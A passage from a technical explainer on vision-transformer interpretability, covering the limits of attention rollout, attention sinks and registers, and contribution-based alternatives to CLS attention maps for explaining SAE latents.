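| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

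The order flips at a weight of about 0.74. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner et al., 2021) measured, for each token in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the length of the vector on the residual connection divided by the length of the vector that the attention or MLP step adds. In the first half of the network, this ratio was high for the CLS token and lower for the patch tokens, and in the second half this reversed. So the CLS token changes mostly in the later layers, and the patch tokens mostly in the earlier ones. A single weight for all tokens and layers can't represent this difference. Length is only a rough measure of importance, but the pattern suggests that rollout overstates how much the patch tokens mix in the later layers.

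Raghu and colleagues also found that final patch tokens away from the image's edges were most similar to the input patch at their own position. A late token can contain information from elsewhere and still mostly represent its own patch. When it does, raw attention in a late layer may be less misleading than the argument for rollout implies.

The balance between attention and the residual connection also depends on the model. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) compares the length of the vector the CLS token receives from the patches with the length of the one it keeps through the residual connection. It concludes that in larger models the residual connection disconnects the CLS token's output from the patch tokens. Rollout would still assign half of each layer's weight to attention in those models.

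Rollout averages the heads in each layer without accounting for how much each head's output matters. Suppose one of a layer's 12 heads gives a beak patch a weight of 0.60 and the other 11 give it 0.005 each. The average is about 0.055, which understates the patch's influence if the beak latent depends mostly on that one head's output. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity and also describe a single-head version, which uses that head's matrix in the layer of interest and the averaged matrices in all the layers below. They advise against following one head in isolation through the whole network because the model mixes the heads' outputs after every attention step.

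**Rollout ignores MLPs and value vectors.** An MLP can strengthen or erase information a token has already received, but rollout counts the route that information took at full strength even if an MLP erases all of it. Rollout also treats equal attention weights as delivering equal amounts of content, although the value vectors they multiply can differ in length.

Like a single layer's attention map, a rollout map is also the same for every feature that a researcher reads from the CLS vector.

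### Why deep products lose contrast

Each row of a rollout matrix is a weighted average of the rows from the layer below, so the rows become more alike as the layers accumulate. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed this with a measure from probability theory called the Dobrushin coefficient:

$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

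This coefficient is the largest difference between any two rows. It is 1 if two tokens draw on entirely different inputs and 0 if all rows are identical. The coefficient of a product of matrices is never larger than the product of their coefficients, so the differences between rows can shrink quickly.

In the two-layer example, the coefficient of layer 1 (with the identity mixed in) is 0.55. If a model repeated this layer 12 times, the rollout's coefficient would be at most $0.55^{12}$, or about 0.0008. The CLS token, p1 and p2 would all have nearly the same row, about $[0.11, 0.60, 0.29]$. This row still gives p1 about twice the weight of p2, so the map isn't flat. But it would look the same for any token, so it would no longer show anything specific to the CLS token.

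Biccari and colleagues stress that a coefficient near zero means only that the rows agree. The row they agree on may spread its weight evenly or put all of it on one token. They also show that the identity matrix limits how fast the rows converge. When there are many tokens, the coefficient of a single layer can't be much below one half. This limit does little to prevent convergence in a deep model, since halving the coefficient at each of twelve layers leaves only 1/4,096.

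They measured the effect in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables, with one token for each variable. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 layers and 0.0000015 with 20, while prediction accuracy barely changed. The shared row was also fairly even, and moving about 7% or 8% of its weight would have made it uniform.

Stretching a plot's colour scale hides such low contrast, as it does in single-layer maps. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), for example, rescales its rollout maps so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Printing the original smallest and largest weights next to the map would show how much contrast there was.

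Biccari and colleagues also compared rollout with a gradient-based attribution method. On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their six top-ranked variables, depending on the model's depth, but the correlation between their rankings of all 72 variables was close to zero. This suggests that in these models, the variables rollout ranked highest had some connection with the prediction, while its ordering of the rest was almost unrelated to it.

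Vision transformers show the same convergence. In *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, Rola (2026) computed rollouts for DINOv2 models and averaged them over 512 photographs. The averaged rollouts had coefficients of 0.093 for the 12-layer small model, 0.075 for the 12-layer base model and 0.0022 for the 24-layer large model. Averaging can only lower the coefficient, so a single photograph's rollout may keep more contrast.

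The large model's patch tokens are good enough to outline objects and estimate the depth of each part of a scene, so the model can't be giving nearly every token the same mixture of the image, as the last number would imply if taken literally. Rola concludes that something rollout leaves out must keep the tokens distinct, such as the value vectors, the MLPs or the true weight of the residual connections. DINOv2 learns separate multipliers for what each attention and MLP step adds, so rollout's weight of 0.5 isn't accurate for this model.

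*Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) proves that a network made only of attention layers drives all its tokens towards the same vector as it gets deeper. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) explains that residual connections slow this convergence because information that skips a layer passes through one fewer matrix. Rollout includes residual connections, but at a fixed strength that may be too low to keep its rows as distinct as the real tokens.

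### Variants

The original ViT paper brought rollout to vision transformers, using it to make heat maps. The researchers averaged the attention weights across the heads of a ViT-L/16 and multiplied the resulting matrices across all layers. They concluded that the model attends to regions relevant to the class, and printed a random selection of maps as well as their chosen examples. Their short description doesn't mention the identity matrix, which accounts for the residual connections. Leaving it out of the two-layer example would raise p1's lead over p2 from about 1.4:1 to almost 5:1, so anyone comparing rollout maps from two papers should check how each handled the residual connections.

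Later versions of rollout are mostly meant to produce sharper maps. *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)* offers several ways to combine the heads and an option to remove the lowest attention weights. One of its examples takes the maximum over the heads instead of the average and discards the lowest 90% of the weights.

Taking the maximum over heads keeps the weight of 0.60 that one head gave the beak patch in the earlier example, which averaging would reduce to 0.055. It also keeps any strong weight that a single head gives to a patch of river, even if that head doesn't matter for the feature. The rows also no longer sum to one, so the code has to rescale them before the entries can be read as shares.

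Discarding 90% of the attention weights in a ViT-B/16 leaves each token with an average of about 20 of its 197. This removes many weak routes that would otherwise add up to diffuse attention over the whole image. But the model did use those weights, and a feature like the "Green Image" latent, whose evidence is spread over the scene, may depend on them. There is no theoretical reason to discard exactly 90%. A researcher who tries several settings and keeps the map that best covers the kingfisher is selecting for plausibility, much like someone who picks the attention head with the best-looking map.

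Other researchers have changed which layers go into the product. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* plots the CLS token's attention in every layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers. In an example photograph of a polecat, attention is noisy in the early layers, concentrates on the animal in the middle layers and drifts towards parts of the background in the final layers. The paper therefore multiplies only the attention matrices from layers 7 to 12. This range was selected by using each candidate map to pick patches and measuring how well a larger model could classify the image from those patches alone. For the somewhat larger DeiT-Small, the best range started at layer 5, so the best range can differ between models.

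The shorter product traces the CLS token's attention back to the patch tokens that enter layer 7, which six layers have already mixed, and not to the original patches. The difference may be small if those tokens still mostly represent their own patches, but otherwise the problem that rollout was meant to solve returns. In the two-layer example, dropping layer 1 leaves the CLS row of layer 2, $[0.6, 0.05, 0.35]$, which gives p2 seven times as much weight as p1, the same ratio as raw attention.

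## Why do some attention maps highlight empty background?

Suppose the last layer's CLS attention map for the kingfisher photograph is dark over the bird and has three bright squares in plain sky. Maps like this are common. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found such spots in DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III, which learns from class labels. Of the models they compared, only the original DINO had maps without them. The scattered dots that Walmer and colleagues saw in later layers of a supervised model and CLIP may be the same phenomenon.

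A few background patches can receive a large share of the CLS token's attention. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) ran the large DINOv2 model on 100 photographs and measured the CLS token's attention in the last layer. The background patches that each received more attention than any object patch together received 28.6% of the total. All the object patches together received 41.5%, and the rest of the background received 22.1%.

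The colour scale of a heat map makes the imbalance look worse. If one sky patch has a weight of 0.15 and each beak patch has 0.01, the beak appears at about 7% of full brightness, even though 0.01 is about twice what each patch would get if attention were spread evenly over 196 patches.

### Long vectors in plain patches

Darcet and colleagues noticed that the patches behind the bright spots had output vectors with unusually large norms (lengths). In the giant DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but a separate group had much higher norms. The researchers chose a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of tokens exceeded it. These high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after about a third of the training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest had them.

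To see where the high-norm tokens occur, Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first transformer layer. The patches that later became high-norm tokens were very similar to their neighbours, as patches of sky or wall are. High-norm tokens were also more common near the edges of the image and in certain vertical stripes. The stripes came from how DINOv2's training code resized its position embeddings, not from the content of the photographs.

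They then tested what a single patch token contains by training simple linear models to recover three things from it:

- **Position.** The linear model named the patch's exact place in the grid for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm tokens.
- **Pixels.** The error in reconstructing the patch's own pixels was 18.4 for ordinary tokens and 25.2 for high-norm tokens.
- **Class.** On CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species, a classifier that received one ordinary token per image was right 18.6% of the time. With one high-norm token it was right 84.9% of the time, close to the 91.3% it reached with the CLS token.

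A token at an empty patch of sky can contain information about the species of a bird elsewhere in the picture. The size of the effect depends on the task. On ImageNet, linear probe accuracy was 65.8% for ordinary tokens and 69.0% for high-norm ones. A linear probe can show that the information is present, but it can't show whether the model uses it.

Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. If so, giving a model spare tokens should stop it from reusing patch tokens this way. They retrained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with extra tokens called registers. Like the CLS token, registers have learned starting values, but the model discards them after the last layer.

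The high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three models, and the registers had the high norms instead. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2's maps, though Darcet and colleagues used four in most experiments. In a test on aircraft types, a classifier using one high-norm patch token from a model without registers scored 73.3%, and one using the register from a model with a single register scored 71.1%.

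### Which claims held up in 2026

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated this work on several sizes of DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT3 (another name for DeiT-III). They labelled the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers and ran the three probes again. Each cell gives the result for ordinary tokens first and for outliers second:

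| Model | Position accuracy | Pixel error | Class accuracy (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (giant) | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B (base) | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M (medium) | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S (small) | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |

The claim that outliers carry more information about the whole image held in the first three models. DINOv2-S serves as a contrast because it has no distinct group of high-norm tokens. Its top 2% are only the upper end of an ordinary range, and their class accuracy is almost equal to that of its other tokens. In every model, outliers had less information about their own pixels. They clearly lost position information only in the DINOv2 models, since even the ordinary tokens in the other two contain very little.

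The claim about redundant regions also held. In DINOv2-G, outlier patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal patches to lie in low-information areas, and OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M showed a similar pattern. Adding registers again made DINOv2-G's attention maps cleaner, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.3%. Baxevanakis and colleagues couldn't test registers in the other model families because no pretrained versions with registers were available.

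Model size is a poor predictor of whether a model has high-norm tokens. Small DeiT3 and base OpenCLIP models had them, and OpenCLIP-B had about as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, or more. Darcet and colleagues had also seen outliers in base-size models outside the DINOv2 family, so the size threshold was mainly a finding about DINOv2.

The bright spots in attention maps are not always high-norm tokens. In DINOv2-G, a map of the CLS token's attention looks nearly identical to a map of the output norms. But in DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found images where one patch dominates the attention map but doesn't stand out in the norm map. They call this patch a high-attention token to distinguish it from a high-norm token.

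Part of this mismatch probably arises because they measured the norms at the output of the last layer, while that layer's attention weights depend on the vectors that enter it. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that the highest norms in DINOv2-L drop in the last layer, so they looked for outliers one layer earlier. When Ma and colleagues also looked one layer earlier, the background patches they had selected purely by attention had an average norm of 523, compared with about 55 for other patches.

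Layer normalisation rescales every token before the model computes queries and keys, so a long vector doesn't attract attention just by being long. Its direction has to match the CLS token's query. A researcher who checks only the output norms of DINOv2-L could easily conclude that a patch of sky highlighted in the attention map is ordinary.

### How a patch becomes an attention sink

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of what its patch contains. The term comes from research on language models, where certain tokens behave the same way.

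In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) present evidence that the patch's content matters little. They found about two or three sinks per image in a large CLIP model. When they masked the strongest sink in the middle layers, another patch developed a long vector and replaced it, and when they masked that one, a third took over. The replacements appeared in a rough order.

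Jiang and colleagues traced the long vectors to a small number of neurons. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the norms of some patches jump after the MLP of layer 6, and the CLS token's attention concentrates on those patches directly afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP are consistently very active there. To test whether such neurons cause the long vectors, they copied each neuron's highest activation to patches they chose and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norms and the attention moved to the chosen patches, even when those patches formed the shape of a heart.

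Jiang and colleagues also hid text from CLIP by moving the outliers onto it. A written label on an object can make CLIP misclassify the object, and this happened on 50.5% of the images in a test set built for the purpose. Moving the outliers onto the text lowered the rate to 7.5%, about the same as covering the text in the image itself (7.6%). This is stronger evidence than a probe provides that a patch loses its local content when it becomes an outlier.

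Ma and colleagues looked for an earlier cause in DINOv2-L. The patches that later became sinks first paid unusually high attention to the CLS token, reaching a weight of 0.40 in layer 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the CLS token began to concentrate on them around layers 18 to 20. Ma and colleagues then capped how much attention any patch could pay to the CLS token:

| Highest allowed weight from a patch to the CLS token | Average norm of the sink patches | Their share of the CLS token's attention |
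|---|---|---|
| No limit | 523 | 28.6% |
| 0.3 | 354 | 24.7% |
| 0.2 | 289 | 21.6% |
| 0.1 | 173 | 13.9% |
| 0 | 124 | 11.5% |

Both effects shrink steadily as the cap tightens, although Ma and colleagues never changed the CLS token's own attention weights. This is good evidence that reading from the CLS token helps create the sinks. It is only part of the cause, because the norms stay at more than twice the usual level even with no such reading. The account also fits the neurons that Jiang and colleagues found, because patches could first copy information from the CLS token and an MLP could then lengthen their vectors.

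This suggests that, in the kingfisher image, the CLS token gathers information about the bird in the earlier layers, a patch of sky copies some of it, and the CLS token reads it back near the end. The last layer's map shows only the final step. Attention rollout doesn't reliably correct this, because half of each layer's weight stays with the sky token by assumption and because other tokens also attend to the sky token.

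In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that high norms are a late symptom of a wider problem, in which training with only image-level labels spreads information about the object into background tokens. They measured how often the patch whose final vector was most similar to the CLS vector lay inside the box around the object. The rate was 42.7% for a supervised ViT, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet, an older type of network without attention. Registers removed the high-norm tokens but did not bring the class information back to the object, as the rate with registers was 41.5%. DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, reached only 45.3%.

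Su (2026) takes a similar view in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*. In small DINO models, adding four registers raised a segmentation score for the patch tokens from 42.8 to 44.3, while using attention that can give irrelevant tokens exactly zero weight raised it to 48.8. Su didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

### Registers without retraining

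Retraining a large model to clean up its maps is expensive and produces a different model. Jiang and colleagues instead add a test-time register, one extra token that starts as all zeros, without changing the model's weights. They move the activations of the neurons that produce the outliers onto this token, which removes the high norms and excess attention from the image patches.

Moving the outliers to a register barely changes overall performance. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 classified 71.3% of ImageNet images correctly without task-specific training, both before and after the move. Setting the neurons that produce the outliers to zero, without adding a register, reduced this accuracy by about 20%. The model evidently depends on the outliers, but they can be in a register instead of the image patches.

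How much registers help depends on the model and the measure. Jiang and colleagues turned the last layer's CLS attention maps into masks and measured their overlap with objects. A test-time register raised the score from 34.7 to 40.0 for OpenCLIP but only from 38.3 to 38.9 for DINOv2-L. DINOv2-L with trained registers scored 33.9, lower than the original, so a map that looks cleaner doesn't always match the object better. Both kinds of register helped DINOv2-L much more in object discovery, which uses the patch tokens' queries, keys or values. The share of correctly located objects on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8% with a test-time register and to 56.2% with trained ones.

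A cleaner attention map from a model with registers may not describe the CLS token better, because the CLS token also attends to the registers, which the usual plot leaves out. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that small and base DINOv2 models attend mainly to patches, while the large and giant models attend more to registers. They recomputed the last attention layer's output for the CLS token using only the patches. In the two smaller models, the result closely matched the full output. In the giant model, the two often differed greatly. For one photograph with a clean attention map, their cosine similarity was −0.009, meaning they had almost nothing in common.

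### What a bright patch of sky means for a feature

If a researcher is studying a bird latent and the attention map for a kingfisher photo is brightest in the sky, the latent may depend on the sky. But the sky token may instead carry information about the bird, in which case the latent could depend entirely on the bird's pixels.

In a supervised ViT-B/16, Shi and colleagues masked the patches whose final vectors were most similar to the CLS vector, most of which were background. Accuracy didn't fall even with more than half of the patches masked. When they masked the least similar patches instead, accuracy dropped sharply. They selected patches by similarity rather than attention, but the result shows that a background token can resemble the model's summary of the image even when masking the pixels underneath it doesn't reduce accuracy.

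The bright patch may carry information about the image, even though high-norm tokens can look like noise because their vectors are almost the same in every image. Lappe and Giese found an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images for the giant model's highest-norm register. They explain that a few very large entries dominate this number, and that layer normalisation shrinks those entries before attention, so the smaller entries can still carry information about the image.

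This information may not be about the bird. In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that test-time registers emphasise properties of the whole scene, such as lighting and colour tone. Their evidence is indirect, because it rests on a moderate correlation between how smoothly the values vary within the token's vector and how smooth the image is. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a bright sky patch carries information about the bird.

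A sink's value vector may also carry little of what makes the patch unusual. In OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues saw the outliers in maps made from queries and keys but not in maps made from value vectors. Such a sink would still affect the result, because it leaves less attention for the other patches.

A researcher can remove the bright patches in several ways. Hiding them in the plot and rescaling the colours changes only the picture, and can reveal a faint pattern over the bird. Masking the tokens inside the model changes the computation, and another patch may become a sink. Adding a test-time register also changes the computation. It preserves overall accuracy but may alter individual latents, so the researcher should compare the latent's activation before and after. If the activation goes from 5.0 to 4.9, the cleaner map probably describes much the same computation, but a fall to 2.1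 means that the modified model processes this image differently. A model retrained with registers has different weights, so an SAE latent from the original model may have no counterpart in it.

### Recognising the problem in a given model

The easiest first check is to look at the raw attention weights. With 196 patches, an even share is about 0.5%, so a patch of plain wall with 10% of the attention has roughly 20 times an even share. If most other tokens also attend strongly to that patch, it is probably a sink. Lu and colleagues average the attention heads in a layer soon after the sinks form, then flag any patch where the CLS token's attention weight is at least as large as its weight on itself. They used layer 13 for a large CLIP model and layer 20 for DINOv2-L, counting from zero. One pass of this rule doesn't catch every sink.

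A histogram of token norms over many images helps separate high-norm tokens from other bright patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues describe three typical histogram shapes. OpenCLIP-B has two distinct groups and obvious spots in its norm maps. DeiT3-S has a single group with a long tail, and its norm maps look noisy without clear spots. DINOv2-B has one narrow group and clean maps. The norms should come from the vectors that enter the plotted attention layer, since the outliers may not show up in the output of DINOv2-L's last layer. A cutoff that works for one model may not work for another. Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and 150 for DINOv2-L.

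For a model with registers, neither check on the patches is enough, because the patches may look normal while most of the CLS token's attention goes to the registers. The researcher also needs to add up the attention that the registers receive. If they receive 70% of the total, the map of the kingfisher shows at most the remaining 30%.

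## Does the map show the feature or only where the token attends?

Suppose the kingfisher is perched in front of a brick wall, and two SAE latents in the CLS vector are active on the photograph, one that seems to respond to bricks and one that seems to respond to beaks. A researcher who plots the CLS attention map to see where each latent comes from will get the same map both times, because neither latent is used to compute it. Registers and a better choice of head or layer can make the map cleaner, but it will still be the same for both latents.

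### What one patch adds to a feature

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the output of an attention layer as a separate sum for each head, following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The layer then adds this vector to the CLS token:

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_i^h\, W_{OV}^h\, \mathbf{z}_i$$

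Here $a_i^h$ is the attention weight from the CLS token to token $i$ in head $h$, and $\mathbf{z}_i$ is token $i$'s vector after layer normalisation. The matrix $W_{OV}^h$ combines the head's value matrix with that head's part of the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs, so $W_{OV}^h\mathbf{z}_i$ is the token's value vector converted back to the model's full width (768 numbers in a ViT-B/16).

To find out how much of this goes to a feature with direction $\mathbf{w}$, take the dot product with $\mathbf{w}$. Token $i$ contributes:

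$$c_i(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_h a_i^h \;\, \mathbf{w}\cdot(W_{OV}^h\,\mathbf{z}_i)$$

Each term is an attention weight times a projection, which measures how much of the feature the token's converted value vector contains. The map shows only the attention weights.

Every feature read from the same CLS vector therefore has the same map. The attention weights don't depend on $\mathbf{w}$, so replacing $\mathbf{w}$ with another direction changes the projections but not the weights or any average, maximum or threshold of them. The SAE that Oh and colleagues trained on CLS tokens keeps 128 latents active for each photograph, and all 128 would share one map.

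The kingfisher photograph, reduced to one head and three patches, shows how misleading this can be:

| | Wall | Beak | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight (the map) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Projection on "brick" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to "brick" | 0.70 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Projection on "beak" | 0 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to "beak" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The map is correct for the brick latent, since the wall is the brightest patch and supplies 0.70 of the total of 0.72. For the beak latent, however, the darkest of the three patches supplies 0.30 of the total of 0.32, or 94%. A researcher who relied on the map would probably conclude that the "beak" label was wrong and that the latent responds to walls.

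There is no general limit on how much the map and the contributions can disagree. Summed over heads, each of the 196 patches contributes one 768-dimensional vector to the CLS token. If these vectors are linearly independent, as 196 vectors can be in 768 dimensions, then for any pattern of 196 contributions there is some direction $\mathbf{w}$ that produces it. Learned features aren't arbitrary directions, and training may well make the patches that receive more attention also contribute more to the feature. But checking this for a particular latent requires the projections, which the map doesn't include.

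Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023) raise the same objection about classes in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*. An attention map does not depend on the classifier applied to the CLS vector, so a photograph of a dog and a cat has the same map for both classes. They propose a gradient-based correction.

### Why rollout has the same problem

Attention rollout combines only attention weights and identity matrices, so its map can't depend on $\mathbf{w}$ either. Tracing attention back to the original patches doesn't make up for this, even in a network where rollout is exactly right.

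Imagine a network without MLPs or layer normalisation, in which every $W_{OV}$ is the identity matrix and each layer gives half its weight to the residual connection. The final CLS vector is then $\sum_i R_i\,\mathbf{x}_i$, where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the starting vector of token $i$ and $R_i$ is its rollout weight. The feature's activation is:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\sum_i R_i\,\mathbf{x}_i = \sum_i R_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i)$$

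Each patch's contribution is still a weight times a projection, but rollout plots only the weight. If the rollout weights were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the projections in the table would give the same contributions to "brick" and "beak" as before.

In a real network, the layers also transform the vectors along the way, so the projection on the original patch isn't enough to correct the map. In their study of rollout, Biccari and colleagues specify that they use "influence" and "information flow" to mean what the rollout matrix encodes, not how the model's vectors actually change.

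### Putting the projection back

The contribution formula covers one layer, and the last attention layer of a ViT-B/16 makes only one of the 24 additions to the CLS token. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) writes out the whole sum:

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{final}} = \mathbf{z}_{\text{start}} + \sum_{\ell}\mathbf{m}_\ell + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\mathbf{c}_{\ell,h,i}$$

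Here $\mathbf{m}_\ell$ is what the MLP of layer $\ell$ adds, and $\mathbf{c}_{\ell,h,i}$ is what token $i$ adds through head $h$ of layer $\ell$. Only the last group of terms can be divided among the patches.

Gandelsman and colleagues introduced this kind of decomposition for CLIP and tested which terms matter. They replaced groups of terms with their averages over the ImageNet validation images, removing image-specific information, and measured CLIP's classification accuracy. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered accuracy from 70.22% to 67.04% in a ViT-B/16 and from 75.25% to 74.12% in a ViT-L/14. Replacing the terms from every attention layer except the last four made little difference.

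This helps anyone who wants to divide CLIP's final vector among the patches, because the terms that can be divided mostly determine the class. But it covers only direct effects, and an early layer can still matter by changing the input to later layers. Joseph and colleagues found that the number of active SAE latents in the CLS token of CLIP's ViT-B/32 rises sharply around layers 6 and 7, so the token holds a lot of information well before the final layer. Accuracy is also averaged over many classes, so a single latent could still get most of its activation from an MLP.

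CLIP maps its final CLS vector into a space that it shares with captions, so any caption supplies a direction $\mathbf{w}$. For each patch, Gandelsman and colleagues add up the contributions from all heads and layers and take the dot product with the caption's direction. They compared the resulting maps with object outlines on 4,276 ImageNet photographs, using captions that name the class:

| Map | Pixels labelled correctly | Mean intersection over union |
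|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 60.63% | 40.64 |
| Raw attention | 65.67% | 43.83 |
| Contributions to the caption's direction | 75.21% | 54.50 |

The gain over raw attention is large, but the projections may not account for all of it. Gandelsman and colleagues also subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes, which removes anything bright regardless of class, but they didn't apply this correction to raw attention. The test scores maps by how well they match an outline, so it measures plausibility and doesn't check whether the map moves when the feature changes.

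"Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" used captions to label directions in the output of individual heads, then mapped how much each patch contributes to one direction in one head. In a layer 22 head that responds to geographic locations, the patches on the Eiffel Tower contribute to the direction labelled "Photo taken in Paris, France". In another head, triangles in the image contribute most to a direction labelled "isosceles triangle". These are selected pictures, so they can't show how often the method works. The same calculation works for a probe direction or the encoder row of an SAE latent. If the feature comes from the CLS vector before its projection into the space shared with captions, the calculation omits that projection.

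The projections alone make a poor map too. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, compared several sources of patch features in CLIP on COCO photographs. For each labelled object, they checked whether the patch that best matched the object's name lay inside the object's box:

| Patch feature | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Final patch token | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Last layer's value vectors, without attention weights | 21.8% | 26.4% |
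| Last layer's contributions to the CLS token | 65.7% | 68.9% |

Multiplying the value vectors by the CLS token's attention weights tripled their accuracy in the smaller model. So attention selects useful patches in CLIP's last layer. Liu and colleagues didn't test the attention weights alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the projections add.

*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) gives a way to examine the projections in ordinary classifiers, which have no caption space. The final layer has one row of weights for each class, and each row is a direction in the same space as the tokens. Multiplying any token in any layer by these rows gives class scores for that token. In a ViT-B/16, 67.04% of the patch tokens in the last layer gave the correct class the highest score, although the model was trained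 to classify only from the CLS token.

To make a map, Vilas and colleagues apply the class rows to the CLS token just after an attention step and compute how the score for a class would change if the token attended slightly more to each patch. For a feature that is a single direction, the derivative is simple:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_i^h}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\sum_{h,j} a_j^h\,W_{OV}^h\,\mathbf{z}_j = \mathbf{w}\cdot(W_{OV}^h\,\mathbf{z}_i)$$

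The attention map leaves out this projection. Vilas and colleagues use the classification loss instead of a single score, which amounts to using a direction that favours the chosen class over its competitors. In the brick wall example, a map that includes the projection would show 0, 3.0 and 0.1 for the beak latent, with the beak brightest.

The method gives a separate map for each class, head and layer. For a photograph of an impala that the model classified as an ibex, Vilas and colleagues could compare the regions that support each class. But a patch with a large projection contributes nothing if the CLS token doesn't attend to it. The map shows what the token would gain from more attention to a patch. Multiplying the map by the attention weights shows what the token received.

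### What a contribution can't tell you

Contributions can be negative, unlike attention weights. If the sky's projection on "brick" were −1.0 instead of 0.1, the sky would lower the latent's activation by 0.20, but the attention map would still show the sky as brighter than the beak. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found something similar in language models, where the first token often acts as an attention sink. Its value vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Shrinking this vector towards zero made the model's predictions steadily worse, so the sink's opposition to the other tokens seems to be useful. They didn't test vision transformers, so it is worth checking whether a bright patch of sky sometimes suppresses a latent.

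Layer normalisation makes the contributions depend on one another. Before the final CLS vector reaches the classifier or CLIP's caption space, the model subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Gandelsman and colleagues fix both numbers at their values for the photograph being analysed. The contributions then add up correctly for that photograph, but they don't predict exactly what would happen if a patch were removed. For instance, if removing the wall reduced the standard deviation from 2.0 to 1.6, every remaining contribution would grow by 25%.

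An SAE adds its own cut-off. If the beak latent's encoder subtracts 0.40 before the ReLU, a total of 0.32 leaves the latent at zero, even though the beak contributed 0.30. An SAE that keeps only the largest activations can also set the latent to zero when other latents have larger activations.

The most serious limitation is that each contribution belongs to a token, and late patch tokens contain information from all over the image. Vilas and colleagues measured this in a ViT-B/32 on photographs with object outlines. In the last layer, the correct class scored highest for 71.91% of the tokens on the labelled object and 56.24% of the tokens elsewhere. When the researchers removed the object's tokens at the input, the figure for the remaining tokens fell to 38.68%. So some of the class information in background tokens came from the object, but much of it came from the background itself. The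 model may have learned, for example, that water often appears with certain birds.

Almost all of this information arrives through attention between patches. When Vilas and colleagues blocked that attention, the share of patch tokens that identified the class fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Blocking the patches' attention to the CLS token instead made no difference. In DINOv2-L, however, Ma and colleagues could weaken the sinks by limiting how much patches attend to the CLS token. A background token can evidently pick up information about the kingfisher either from other patches or from the CLS token.

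If the contribution map for the beak latent is bright at a patch of wall, the wall's token supplied the feature in that layer, but the feature may still have originated in the beak's pixels.

### The argument over attention as explanation

A related argument from language research often comes up when people defend or attack attention maps. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers that apply a single attention step to the output of a BiLSTM, a network that reads text in both directions. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction.

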